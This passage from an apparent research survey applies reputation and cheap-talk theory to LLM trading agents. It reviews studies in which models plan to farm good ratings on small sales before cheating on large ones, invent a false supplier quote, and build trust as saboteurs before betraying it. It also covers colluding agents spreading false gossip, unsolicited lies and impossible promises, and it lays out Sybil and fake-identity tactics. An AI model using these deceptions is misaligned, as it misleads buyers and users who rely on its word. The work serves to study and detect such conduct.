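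An honest mechanic will sometimes get three cars in a row that really need new engines. If he replaces all three, customers who follow Bayes' rule will raise their estimate of the probability that he is dishonest from 10% to 47%. A single tune-up would have proved him honest. Once he is close to losing his customers, he therefore has reason to give a tune-up to a car that needs a new engine. Customers who foresee this have no reason to visit him, since he will do the wrong repair to look honest.

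*When is reputation bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) identifies two conditions behind this collapse: customers can stay away, and they could take anything the long-lived player does to attract them as a sign that it is bad. The seller-and-buyer game meets only the first condition, because delivering a high-quality unit never looks like cheating. An LLM agent that advises customers as well as selling to them is more like the mechanic. To avoid looking greedy, it may recommend the cheap product to a customer who needs the expensive one. Ely and Välimäki find that such losses are avoidable if the customers also care about the long run.

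### Proving ability instead of honesty

A buyer may also worry that the seller can't make good products. Bengt Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999) models a manager whose ability nobody knows at first, including the manager. Output depends on ability, effort and luck, and employers set future pay according to how able the manager seems. The manager works hard to look able. Employers expect this and allow for it when they judge his ability, so if he slacked, he would look less able than he was. As his record grows and his ability becomes clear, extra effort has less effect on employers' estimate of it, and he works less.

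This gives buyers much weaker protection against dishonesty. In the seller-and-buyer game, one high-quality delivery proves that the seller can make good products, and a second adds no proof. If every capable seller were strategic, buyers would learn from that delivery only that the seller could choose whether to cheat.

The title of Mailath and Samuelson's *Your reputation is who you're not, not who you'd like to be* (1998) sums up a related idea. In the theory they published in 2001, a competent firm works hard to avoid looking like an incompetent one. As with changing types, the firm keeps this incentive only if customers' doubt is renewed, which happens here because they think an incompetent owner might have taken over.

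Researchers could tell the two motives apart by giving buyers verifiable proof of a seller's ability. A seller that made good products to prove its competence would then have less reason to continue, but one that was imitating an honest type would keep making them because buyers would still be unsure of its honesty.

### What a strategic reputation looks like in the logs

A strategic seller that imitates an honest one should leave three patterns in the records of a simulation, and each suggests an experiment.

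A strategic seller's honesty should fall near the end of the game, at a point that depends on how many rounds remain. In the ten-round game with a 10% belief in the honest type, cheating begins in round seven. If the researcher announces twenty rounds instead, it should begin in round seventeen. Changing the length helps distinguish strategic cheating from the decline that may occur when an LLM agent loses track of earlier events as its history grows. Such an agent would still deteriorate around round seven of the longer game. The researcher also needs many runs, since in each run a strategic seller cheats at most once before buyers stop trusting it, and often not at all.

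A strategic seller's conduct should also depend on who can see it. If later buyers can't learn what the seller delivered, each sale is effectively a one-off, and the seller cheats immediately. Andon Labs guesses that Fable 5 shows this pattern, with limits that depend on how easily someone could detect an act. To test this, researchers should give two groups of sellers identical prices and costs but show later buyers only one group's deliveries. The difference should have an unremarkable cause, such as a fault in the ratings page, because announcing that nobody is watching may make an agent suspect a test.

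Finally, a strategic seller should be honest on small orders and cheat on large ones. In the ten-round game, cheating in round one gains $2 a unit but forfeits $26 of expected later profit, so only an unexpected order of more than 13 units would tempt the seller. By round five, an order of more than five units is enough. Honest mistakes should happen at about the same rate per unit regardless of order size, though a researcher would need to check that large orders aren't harder to fulfil.

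Lei and colleagues looked for this third pattern, which they call "value imbalance", in TruthMarketTwin. Judging by what sellers said when questioned before each decision, rather than by their sales, about 23% planned to build up ratings on low-value sales and exploit those ratings on more valuable ones, far fewer than planned to exploit the end of the game.

Such plans are also surprising in this market because buyers bought everything, so ratings had no effect on sales. Under those conditions, the theory predicts that sellers will cheat in every round without first building a reputation. Sellers nevertheless made between 13 and 26 high-quality units a round. They may have cared somewhat about honesty, or they may have misjudged the market. Their instructions warned that buyers would not necessarily buy everything, so a seller could reasonably have believed that its ratings mattered.

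An agent that is honest by disposition should show none of the three patterns. It is unclear how common such agents are. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) summarises earlier research on LLM agents in markets as repeatedly finding that honesty declines once it is no longer profitable. Steady honesty in all three experiments would be good evidence of an honest disposition, but an agent that never thinks ahead could produce the same results. GPT-4o mini may be one such short-sighted agent, as it cooperated 96% of the time in games that would probably end at once. One check is to have the same model play the buyer. If it becomes wary of high-quality claims as the last round approaches, it understands why a seller might cheat then, so short-sightedness is a less likely explanation for its own honesty as a seller.

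Honest agents also make it more profitable to imitate them. If buyers believe that 60% of sellers are committed to honesty, they buy in all ten rounds, and a strategic seller earns $42 by cheating only in the tenth. If buyers believe the share is 10%, a strategic seller earns $30.

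## How does reputation work among strangers, and how is it manipulated?

A seller's record can keep it honest only if later buyers learn how it treated earlier ones. In a large market, two agents may trade once and never meet again, and a deceived buyer may have no way to warn others. Honest trade can still survive if agents respond to a deception by changing how they treat everyone, or if they pass on information about who did what.

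### Punishing strangers for what a stranger did

*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that a population can sustain cooperation even when each agent knows only its own experience. Everyone starts by cooperating. An agent that meets a defector defects against everyone it meets from then on, including agents that have done nothing wrong. Those agents do the same, so a single defection spreads through the population and eventually comes back to the agent that started it. Economists call this community enforcement, or contagion.

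Suppose 100 agents pair off at random each round to play the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, and one of them starts defecting. The number of defectors roughly doubles each round at first, reaching about half the population after six rounds and nearly all of it after nine. The first defector earns close to 5 a round for several rounds, so it ends up worse off than a cooperator only if δ is about 0.9 or more. With a single permanent partner, the threshold is 0.5.

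Victims also have to be willing to carry out the threat, and *Lecture 16* (Pei, 2023) explains why they might not be. An agent that has just met its first defector thinks that almost everyone else is still cooperating. Defecting would speed up the collapse of cooperation, so the agent may prefer to accept its loss and keep cooperating. Kandori's result therefore requires that an agent lose a great deal by cooperating with a defector, and the required loss becomes implausibly large as the population grows.

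An accidental defection also sets off contagion, just as a deliberate one does. If each of the 100 agents accidentally defects once in a thousand rounds, the first accident happens after about ten rounds on average, and cooperation collapses within another nine.

*Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) deals with both problems by making the punishment temporary. After each round, all agents see the same random number, and if it is high enough, they forget the past and return to cooperating. Since this amnesty will probably end the contagion soon, a victim gains less by trying to slow it down and is more willing to punish. Accidents then do only temporary damage. Ellison also showed that sufficiently patient agents can sustain cooperation without the shared random number, although Pei notes that repeated accidents will then eventually destroy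 it. Agents that always defect are a harder problem, because after an amnesty the other agents may suspect that many defectors remain.

In the seller-and-buyer game, contagion fails for a simpler reason. Being deceived by one seller gives a buyer no reason to think the next will cheat too. Refusing a high-quality unit from an honest seller would cost the buyer $4 and punish the wrong seller, so the buyer keeps buying and other sellers don't learn of the deception.

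Deb and González-Díaz (2019) found an elaborate way around this for large populations of patient agents. As Pei describes it, agents trade honestly for a long period, then every seller cheats for a period and buyers tolerate it, and then honest trade resumes permanently. A buyer that meets a cheat in the first period waits until the second to stop buying, when refusing no longer means turning down honest sellers. Agents from different companies seem very unlikely to arrive at such a scheme unless someone announced it.

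*Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, the gossip study described earlier, proves that every agent will defect if only the two parties see what happened. This is compatible with Kandori because the proof assumes that no pair ever meets twice. In an endless game, that requires an endless supply of new partners, and a defection spreading among them may never get back to the agent that started it.

### Helping those who have helped others

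Kandori also showed that patient agents can reach any mutually beneficial outcome if each carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, that changes according to known rules. Biologists developed a simple rule of this kind to explain why people help strangers. In the donor game, one agent can give another a benefit *b* at a smaller cost *c* to itself, and the two never meet again. Under the image scoring rule that Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed in 1998, an agent's score rises when it helps and falls when it refuses, and donors help only recipients with good enough scores. Agents then have a reason to help strangers, because doing so makes other strangers more likely to help them, a process called indirect reciprocity.

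Let *q* be the chance that a donor knows the recipient's score, and suppose that donors help when they don't know it. Over one turn as donor and one as recipient, an agent that always helps gives up *c* and receives *b*, so it earns *b* − *c*. An agent that never helps gives up nothing but receives *b* only from donors who don't know its score, so it earns (1 − *q*)*b*. Helping earns more when *qb* > *c*, or *q* > *c*/*b*.

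The seller-and-buyer game has a similar condition. Suppose that each buyer meets the seller only once and refuses to buy if it knows of a past deception. A seller that always cheats earns 6 from its first buyer and 6 from every later buyer that doesn't know. Honesty is at least as profitable when

δ*q* ≥ 1/3.

If every buyer knows the seller's record, the threshold is the same as for a single returning customer. If only half of them know it, δ must be at least 2/3. If fewer than a third know it, even the most patient seller does better by cheating.

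Under image scoring, however, a donor that refuses to help a known cheat loses points just as the cheat did, so donors have a reason to help everyone and leave the punishing to others. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) explain in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* that when there are no cheats, agents that help everyone do as well as those that check scores. The agents that help everyone can therefore gradually take over, which lets cheats return because nobody refuses them any more.

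Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa fixed this flaw with rules that also consider the recipient's reputation. They found eight such rules that can keep cooperation stable when every reputation is either good or bad. All eight let a donor refuse a recipient with a bad reputation without losing its own good reputation.

| What a donor with a good name does | Image scoring | The eight rules |
|---|---|---|
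| Helps a recipient with a good name | Score rises | Stays good |
| Refuses a recipient with a good name | Score falls | Becomes bad |
| Refuses a recipient with a bad name | Score falls | Stays good |
| Helps a recipient with a bad name | Score rises | Depends on the rule |

The difference would have mattered in the dispute over the $2.15 water. When Claude Opus 5 matched GPT-5.6 Sol's price cut, both were selling below the agreed floor, so image scoring would have lowered both agents' reputations. Under the eight rules, Opus 5 would have kept its good reputation because Sol had already broken the agreement. But an observer can apply those rules only if it knows who cut the price first.

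### How sellers game the record

These rules work only if each agent keeps one name and has an accurate record. The easiest way to defeat them is to cheat, drop the name and come back under another. Ford and Strauss, two computer scientists at MIT, argue that online accountability usually fails because people can discard their identities, not because they are anonymous.

If traders can change their names freely, a market can never treat a cheat worse than a newcomer, because the cheat can return under a new name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) shows that a large amount of cooperation is still possible if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established traders for a while. It also proves that no other equilibrium can sustain significantly more cooperation in a large population where traders come and go, can change their names and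 occasionally make mistakes. The result depends on these mistakes, because without them a market could deter cheats, whatever name they used, by threatening to shut down after a single deception.

In the seller-and-buyer game, suppose that buyers accept only low-quality goods from a new name in its first round. An established seller that cheats and then changes its name gains $2 from cheating but earns $1 instead of $4 in the next round. With a discount factor of δ, honesty is the better strategy if 3δ ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 2/3. If δ is only 0.5, buyers have to restrict new names for two rounds to deter cheating. The restriction also applies to honest newcomers, and each round costs the newcomer $3 and its customer another $3.

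An operator that can copy its agents can avoid this penalty for misconduct. The calculation assumes that a seller uses one name at a time, so starting again means giving up a round of full-price trade. But an operator can run spare copies while its main seller keeps trading at full price. Each spare sells low-quality goods honestly for a round, makes a $1 profit, and is then ready to take over when the operator abandons a name with a bad reputation.

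Charging for each name would deter such an operator if the fee exceeded what it could gain by cheating under that name. A fee of just over $2 cancels the gain from deceiving one buyer, but the fee must exceed $60 if a seller can deceive thirty buyers before anyone finds out. Friedman and Resnick point out that entry fees make it safe to trust newcomers but shut out traders who expect to earn little. They also consider giving each person one free name that can't be replaced.

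An operator can also use many false identities at once, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. False buyers are particularly useful because a seller that sells a unit to its own buyer account gets back everything except the platform's commission. If the commission is 10%, a false rating costs the seller 80 cents, but it is worth $3 if it lets a newcomer skip a round of dues.

Genuine buyers may sell good ratings too. A seller that gains $2 by cheating can pay the deceived buyer up to $2 for a good rating and still do no worse than an honest seller. A buyer that will never return gains nothing by warning others, so a purely self-interested one would take the money.

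Other sellers retaliate against bad ratings. Buyers and sellers on eBay used to rate each other, so a buyer who complained risked a bad rating in return. In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings for buyers. A platform can also publish both ratings at the same time, so that neither party sees the other's rating before submitting their own.

When ratings count every sale equally, sellers can profit by being honest on cheap items and cheating on expensive ones. Suppose a seller makes ten honest sales of goods a tenth the usual size, giving up the 20 cents it could have gained by cheating on each, or $2 in all. It then gains $20 by cheating on an order of ten full-size units. Ten of its eleven ratings are still good, but if the platform weighted ratings by price, only 9% of its record would be positive.

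Delayed ratings are a bigger problem when a seller deals with many strangers than when it deals with a single customer. A program can deceive more people in an afternoon than a market trader can. It might serve a thousand before the first complaint appears, gain $2,000 and discard its name. A platform could limit how much a seller can sell under a new name before its first ratings arrive, but this would also slow down honest newcomers.

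### What people did on eBay and in the laboratory

People respond to ratings, but less strongly than to a partner they know. Gary Bolton, Elena Katok and Axel Ockenfels (2004), in *How Effective Are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms?*, compared three laboratory markets. In the first, strangers traded without any information. In the second, strangers had feedback about past conduct, and in the third, the same people traded repeatedly. Feedback made trade among strangers much more efficient, but not as efficient as trade between regular partners. The researchers explain that some of the benefits of trusting and being trustworthy go to the rest of the community. For example, a buyer who takes a chance on an unknown seller produces information that mostly helps other buyers.

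Paul Resnick and colleagues (2006) measured the value of an established name in *The Value of Reputation on eBay*. An experienced dealer sold matched batches of vintage postcards, some under his established name and some under new ones. Buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more under the established name. Because he supplied similar goods under every name, the difference is a good estimate of how much less buyers would pay a seller because he was new.

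At a price of $8, that discount is about 65 cents. If a seller in the seller-and-buyer game cheated and returned under a new name, it would take four discounted sales to lose more than the $2 it gained by cheating.

The postcard researchers also compared new sellers with and without bad ratings and found, to their surprise, that one or two bad ratings made no difference to what buyers would pay. This fits the theory about names that are easy to replace, because a seller would start again under a new name if a bad record were worth less than no record. Another possible explanation is that buyers didn't look closely at new sellers' ratings.

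In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu (2010) followed eBay sellers over time. A seller's weekly sales were growing by about 5% before its first negative rating and shrinking by about 8% afterwards. Further negative ratings arrived 25% faster but did much less damage. Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave, and just before leaving, sellers received more negative ratings than their lifetime average.

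Reputation theory predicts this last pattern, but sellers could instead be leaving because their ratings got worse. A failing business might also ship late and then close without anyone planning to cheat.

### Reputation among language models

Vallinder and Hughes ran an early experiment on indirect reciprocity with LLM agents. In each generation, twelve agents played twelve rounds of a donor game in which the recipient got twice what the donor gave up, and no pair met twice. Each donor saw what the recipient had given in its last turn as donor, what the partner in that turn had given before, and so on for up to three steps. The six richest agents survived to the next generation, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. The experiment ran for ten generations.

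Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents built up cooperation in three of five runs. GPT-4o agents became slightly poorer over the generations in all five, and several Gemini 1.5 Flash populations made gains before their cooperation collapsed. Donors nearly always knew something about the recipient, so *q* was close to 1, well above the cost-benefit ratio of one half. The condition for cooperation therefore held for all three models, but only Claude built cooperation with any consistency. Initial generosity may explain the difference. The first generation gave away an average of 50% to 54% of their resources in the successful Claude runs, and 44% and 47% in the other two, though five runs are too few to be confident about this.

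Cooperation was weaker when donors saw only one step of history, and Gemini's gains disappeared. This would be consistent with agents using something like Ohtsuki and Iwasa's rules, but donors can also learn from a longer history how generous the whole population is, which could also explain the result. In another version, donors could pay to destroy twice that amount of the recipient's wealth. Claude agents did so in 0.06% of encounters and ended up richer than without the option, while Gemini agents did so in 14% and ended up much poorer.

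*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* replaced this automatic record with gossip. After each donation or refusal, the recipient posted a public message about the donor, in one of five tones that showed how strongly it approved or disapproved. Six of the eight models never cooperated without gossip. With it, all eight cooperated at least 60% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-V3.1 in reasoning mode always cooperated. When the agents knew the game would end after a set number of rounds, the reasoning models mostly refused to cooperate even with gossip, as backward induction predicts.

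The researchers also added two colluding agents that always defected, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the colluders, because they checked the gossip against their own experience. That defence would be weaker in a market where agents rarely meet the same partner twice, or against an operator with hundreds of false names.

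When the researchers replaced the messages with a 1 or a 0, cooperation dropped sharply unless the agents shared a convention about what the digits meant. Several models did worse even with a convention. This may be a problem for markets like TruthMarketTwin, which summarises a seller's whole record as a count of thumbs up and thumbs down.

Agents can also base a reputation on very little. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026), GPT-5.1 agents played 188 games of *The Resistance: Avalon*, in which a loyal majority sends teams on missions and a hidden minority tries to sabotage them. In most games, agents kept notes about the other players from earlier games. In one series, the same five agents played 50 games, learning everyone's role after each. The two agents most praised by game 20 then joined 46% more approved missions than the two least praised.

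However, each game assigned roles at random, so an agent's past loyalty did not predict its loyalty in the next game. All five agents also ran on the same model. The favoured pair may have drawn loyal roles more often, in either the early or the later games. One agent recognised the danger and called reliance on past games "a trap if either of you rolled evil this time".

The saboteurs often built trust before abusing it. They let early missions succeed in 9 of the 12 games where the model used medium or high reasoning effort, compared with 27 of 76 other five-player games at low effort. They were instructed to deceive while appearing trustworthy, so this shows that the model can use the tactic, but not that it would do so unprompted. Memory may have helped the loyal players a little. In games with five to ten players, saboteurs won 40 of 60 when agents remembered earlier games and 48 of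 60 when they didn't, but chance could easily explain the difference.

### Tying a record to an agent

Several proposals aim to make agents' records harder to fake. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests using verifiable credentials, digital certificates that carry the issuer's cryptographic signature. A marketplace could sign a credential confirming that a seller had completed a sale. The seller could then show it to later buyers, who could check the signature and decide whether to trust the marketplace. Regulators could revoke an offender's credentials, or even make it illegal to trade with unregistered agents.

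Signatures make it difficult to forge a record, but the seller still chooses which credentials to show. *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (2025) presents this control as an advantage because it protects privacy. It also lets a seller show a hundred honest sales and leave out ten frauds. To notice the omission, a buyer would need the seller's total number of sales or a public list of complaints.

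Tomašev and colleagues propose linking these credentials to a decentralised identifier, a name that an agent or its owner controls without relying on a central authority. An impostor can't sign as that agent without its secret key. But an operator can create as many identifiers as it likes, and Tomašev and colleagues recommend one kind for "disposable agents" that do temporary tasks. Unless a market restricts them, these identifiers are as easy to replace as the pseudonyms that Friedman and Resnick analysed, and honest newcomers will have to accept poor treatment until they establish a good reputation.

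Proof of personhood, a credential showing that an account belongs to a unique human, would make new names scarcer. BrightID checks uniqueness through a person's connections to people it has already verified, and Worldcoin scans irises. Ford and Strauss proposed "pseudonym parties", where people would meet in person and each receive one online persona. Tomašev and colleagues recommend proof of personhood mainly to stop bots from claiming resources meant for people. Requiring it of sellers could make it harder for them to return under new names, but some people might rent out their credentials, and an honest business may need a thousand agents.

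A market could instead attach the record to whoever runs the agent. Credentials can show which person has delegated authority to an agent, and *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) adds that an agent can prove facts about that person, such as accreditation, without revealing unnecessary personal information. If all of an operator's agents shared one record, cheating through any of them would damage the reputation of all of them, and the operator could no longer escape a bad record by switching to another copy.

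Records of how a model behaves are useful because copies of the same model with the same instructions should behave similarly, so a buyer can learn about one copy from another's sales. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) suggests that model auditors could issue credentials, while *TessIndex* (2026) proposes an identity system that would replace agents' unverified claims about their abilities. Like other certificates, these help more with hidden quality than with hidden action. An operator has little to lose by changing its agent's instructions after the audit unless the record is also tied to the operator.

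## When can an agent's words be believed?

A buyer that can't check a seller's record can still consider what the seller tells it. Much of what trading agents write to one another is cheap talk, meaning messages that cost nothing to send, bind no one and can't be verified on arrival. These messages can be informative when the two sides want similar things. Farrell and Rabin (1996) point out in *Cheap Talk* that a misinformed listener makes bad decisions, which then also hurt the speaker. How much a listener can learn therefore depends on how closely their interests match.

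### How much a biased adviser can reveal

Suppose a supplier knows how many bottles of water a vending machine will sell next week, while the buyer who runs the machine knows only that every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The buyer wants to order exactly that number, and the supplier wants the buyer to order five more. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the order placed and the order it wanted.

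The supplier can't credibly report an exact number. If the buyer believed the report, the supplier would overstate the true number by five. If the buyer subtracted five to compensate, the supplier would overstate it by ten, and so on. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) showed that vaguer messages avoid this problem. In equilibrium, the supplier reports only which of several ranges contains the true number, and in this example the buyer orders the middle of that range.

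| True demand | Supplier's message | Buyer's order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 13 | "Low" | 7 |
| 13 to 47 | "Medium" | 30 |
| 47 to 100 | "High" | 73 |

A supplier that expects sales of 20 would like an order of 25. The buyer orders 30 if the supplier says "medium" and 73 if it says "high", so exaggerating would move the order much further from 25.

The cuts between the ranges follow from one condition. A supplier whose demand lies exactly on a cut must be indifferent between the two messages. At a demand of 13.3, for example, it wants an order of 18.3, which is halfway between 6.7 and 30. On a scale from 0 to 1, where the supplier's bias *b* is 0.05, this condition makes each range longer than the one below it by 4*b*, or 0.2. If the first range has length *x*, three ranges fit when

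*x* + (*x* + 0.2) + (*x* + 0.4) = 1,

which gives *x* = 0.13 and cuts near 0.13 and 0.47. Four ranges would require 4*x* + 1.2 = 1, which is impossible for a positive *x*, so three is the maximum.

A larger bias allows fewer ranges. Two ranges require *x* + (*x* + 4*b*) = 1, and *x* is positive only if *b* is below 0.25. If the supplier wants the buyer to order at least 25 extra bottles, the buyer can't learn anything from the supplier's messages.

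Even three vague messages help the buyer, who would otherwise always order 50 bottles. They reduce its typical error from about 29 bottles to about 13. The supplier benefits too, because on average it also loses from the buyer's mistakes.

This kind of partial honesty can't occur in the seller-and-buyer game, because every seller would rather be paid $8 than $3, whatever it has made. The seller's claims aren't pure cheap talk, though, because they also set the price.

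### Why agents can always ignore talk

Every cheap-talk game also has an equilibrium in which messages mean nothing. If the buyer ignores the supplier's messages, the supplier may as well send them at random, and if they are random, the buyer is right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and it exists even when both sides want exactly the same thing.

Farrell and Rabin consider babbling absurd when the parties share a language and have no reason to lie. People normally start from the usual meaning of the words, then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. LLM agents also share a language, which should help them avoid babbling. In the gossip experiments described earlier, cooperation dropped sharply when agents could send only digits with no agreed meaning.

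### Two tests for a message

Some messages are about facts, such as the demand for water, and others are about plans, such as the price a seller intends to charge. Farrell and Rabin offer a test for both. A message is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true but not when it is false.

A stated plan must pass a second test, because the speaker can still change its mind. The plan must be self-committing, which means the speaker has a reason to carry it out once the listener believes it.

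Suppose two colleagues want to have dinner together, and one tells the other which restaurant she is going to. Her message passes both tests. If he believes her, he will go there, so she will want to go there too. If she were going elsewhere, she would have no reason to mislead him. A promise to cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma fails both tests. Even if the other player believes the promise, the speaker does better by defecting. A speaker that plans to defect also has a reason to make the promise, because it gains if the other player cooperates.

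The game theorist Robert Aumann objected that a listener may have reason to doubt even a self-committing plan. Farrell and Rabin explain his objection with an example in which two hunters each earn 9 if both hunt stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, she earns 0 and the other earns 8. A hunter who says "I will hunt stag" and is believed does best to keep her word. But a hunter who secretly intends to hunt rabbits also wants to be believed, because she would then earn 8 instead of 7. The listener therefore can't tell from the message what the speaker intends to hunt. Farrell and Rabin accept that this argument has force but suspect that talking would still help the hunters a good deal.

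### Testing a price floor

A proposal to fix prices has the same weakness. Farrell and Rabin imagine two firms, one of which suggests that both cut output to raise the price. If the firms are patient and would both return to competing after a betrayal, the plan is self-committing. But it isn't self-signalling, because a firm that intends to cheat also wants its competitor to accept.

GPT-5.6 Sol's proposal of a $2.15 floor for water fails for this reason. A seller that plans to charge $2.14 needs the others to stay at $2.15, so it has at least as much reason to propose the floor as an honest seller does. The proposal probably fails the other test too, because competitors that only match a price cut give the proposer little reason to keep its word.

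In a footnote, Farrell and Rabin add that such a proposal could be self-signalling if the punishment left a cheat worse off than if nobody had tried to collude. Suppose water sold for $1.65 before the proposal, so that each of the three sellers earned 5 cents a day for every bottle sold on the street. A seller that proposed the floor and undercut it would earn 64 cents on the first day. If a price war at cost followed, and the sellers then went back to $1.65, the war would have to last at least twelve days to leave the cheat worse off, because it would then have given up 65 cents of ordinary profit, counting the day it cheated. A two-day war is enough to deter cheating when sellers return to the floor afterwards, so a punishment that sustains an agreement can still be too mild to make the proposal believable.

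### Testing an invented quote

Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00 for a soda that actually cost it $1.35. Only the first test applies, because this was a claim about a fact. The claim fails that test because a buyer wants the supplier to believe it pays $1.00 whether it actually pays $1.00 or $1.35. A rational supplier that understood this would ignore the quote, but the simulated supplier matched it.

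The supplier may have trusted the buyer's message too much despite knowing the buyer's incentives, which *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) calls credulity, or it may have treated the quote as an offer. A buyer that mentions $1.00 is probably willing to pay that, and a supplier whose costs are lower may accept whether or not the quote is true.

A quote may also carry a little information, for the same reason that "medium" does in the water example. A buyer that wants a deal can exaggerate only so far, because a supplier may give up if the figure is too low.

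Researchers could separate these explanations by asking identical suppliers for a price of $1.00, giving some no reason and falsely telling the others that a competitor charges that price. If both groups gave the same discount, the lie made no difference. If the false quote produced a larger discount, the suppliers were treating it as evidence. Without such a test, the fact that this supplier matched the quote shows that it was easy to bargain with, but is weak evidence that lying would work on a more careful supplier.

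A careful supplier could ask to see an invoice. The negotiation would then fit a different class of models, in which the speaker can withhold information but can't lie about it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts these models with cheap talk. A buyer that really paid $1.00 would willingly show the invoice, so the supplier could reasonably take a refusal as a sign that the buyer had paid more.

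### Telling small truths to prepare a large lie

When agents deal with each other repeatedly, their words can be worth believing even if they would not be in a single conversation, as long as the listener eventually learns whether they were true. Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) studies an adviser who may be a friend, with the same interests as the listener, or an enemy, with opposite interests. An enemy may tell the truth for a while so that the listener will believe a lie when more is at stake.

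In a simple version, an adviser tells a buyer which of two suppliers is reliable, first for a small order and then for a large one. Choosing the right supplier earns the buyer $1 on the small order and $10 on the large one, and choosing the wrong one loses it the same amount. An adviser that is an enemy gains what the buyer loses and loses what the buyer gains. The buyer starts out 60% sure that the adviser is a friend, so it follows the advice.

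An enemy that lies about the small order gains $1, but the buyer then knows it is an enemy and ignores it. An enemy that tells the truth about the small order loses $1, keeps the buyer's trust and gains $10 by lying about the large order, for a total of $9. If later payoffs count as much as earlier ones, telling the truth first earns more whenever the second stake is more than twice the first.

Good advice about a small order is therefore no evidence that the adviser is a friend. The buyer would learn more by raising the first stake. If it were $6 instead of $1, an enemy would gain $6 by lying at once and only $4 by waiting, so it would lie immediately and reveal itself. But the buyer would lose $6 whenever the adviser was an enemy.

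### People lie less than the theory predicts

All these models assume that speakers lie whenever lying benefits them, but many people don't. Uri Gneezy (2005), in *Deception*, had one student tell another which of two options would earn the listener more money. Only the speaker knew the payoffs. A comparison group chose between the same options without sending a message.

| Sender's gain from lying | Listener's loss | Senders who lied | People who took the money when no lie was needed |
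|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% | 66% |
| $1 | $10 | 17% | 42% |
| $10 | $10 | 52% | 90% |

The last column matters because a person may tell the truth out of generosity rather than a dislike of lying. In every case, people were much more willing to take the money openly than to lie for it. They also lied less when the lie did more harm, whereas a purely selfish sender would consider only its own gain.

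In *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, Hongbin Cai and Joseph Tao-Yi Wang (2006) tested Crawford and Sobel's model in the laboratory. As the model predicts, senders revealed less as their interests diverged from the listener's, but they often revealed more than the most informative equilibrium allows.

Promises also affect behavior more than standard game theory predicts. In *Promises and Partnership* (2006), Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg used a hidden-action game much like the one between the seller and the buyer. The first player could end the game with $5 for each, or trust the second player. The second could then keep $14 and leave the first with nothing, or accept $10 and give the first a five-in-six chance of $12. Without messages, 56% of first players trusted and 44% of second players chose the honest $10 option. When the second player could send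 a message beforehand, the rates rose to 74% and 67%.

If traders in the seller-and-buyer game trusted and delivered at these rates, the average buyer would go from losing 27 cents a round to gaining about $1. The gain depends entirely on sellers becoming more honest, because if messages raised trust to 74% but left honesty at 44%, the buyer's average loss would grow to 36 cents. Researchers need to measure both how often agents keep their word and how often others believe them to learn whether talk helps traders cooperate or helps some exploit others.

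### How candid language models are about facts

Language models also reveal more than they would in equilibrium. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, had eight models play the supplier's part in Crawford and Sobel's game. Each model saw a number between 0 and 1, its bias and the payoff rule, then wrote a message. Without further hints, the models usually announced the number plus their bias. In the water example, a supplier that expected sales of 20 would say 25.

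Across the biases tested, from 0.01 to 0.12, the messages carried between 82% and 96% of the information about the number, compared with the 18% to 53% that the most informative equilibrium allows. Instructions that stressed honesty produced almost the same result as instructions that stressed maximising the payoff. A buyer that knows the supplier's bias can subtract it, but one that takes the figure at face value will order too much every time.

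Every model reported the number exactly when its bias was zero, which rules out simple misreading. When the researchers told the models how many ranges the equilibrium had, the four models built for reasoning stated a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages, while the other four almost never did. The reasoning models could therefore play the equilibrium when given a hint, but did not do so unprompted.

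The receiver in the experiment was a statistical program that had learned how each model's messages related to the true number, so a vague message only made the sender's own result worse. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the models would stay candid when vagueness benefits them.

### Telling a lie from a mistake

A false statement about an agent's own action may be a deliberate lie or a mistake. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, used control games to tell the two apart. In the main game, each of 18 models chose an action, then wrote a message to another player, and could gain by misleading that player. In one control, every payoff was zero. In another, the other player had already moved, so the message could not affect the outcome.

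The rate of false messages in the controls gives a rough measure of confusion or habit, and a higher rate in the main game suggests deception. Every model misstated its action in some conditions. The models generally did so more often when it could benefit them, and those that reasoned better tended to do it more. Because this method compares rates, it can't identify which messages were lies.

An agent may also promise something it cannot do. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, give the example of a chatbot that promises a reminder for tomorrow but will not run again until the user writes. They gave models 293 requests of this kind. When the models had no tools and no information about their limits, four small open models failed in 45.9% of responses, either promising something impossible or claiming to have done something they had not. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in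 4.4%, though it also judged its own answers. Telling the small models about their limits cut their failures nearly in half.

Researchers can identify an impossible promise by checking the agent's tools, without guessing at its intentions. The same check would be useful in a market, where a seller agent may promise a refund next week but have no way of sending one. Its customer then loses as much as if the agent had lied. Researchers should also check that an agent still had a record of a truce before counting its breach as a betrayal.

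### How often language models keep promises

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that nine models departed from a publicly announced action in 56.6% of scenarios across six one-round games. The researchers wrote the announcements themselves and told each model that it had made them. The figure therefore shows how little weight the models gave to promises attributed to them, not how often they would choose to make false ones.

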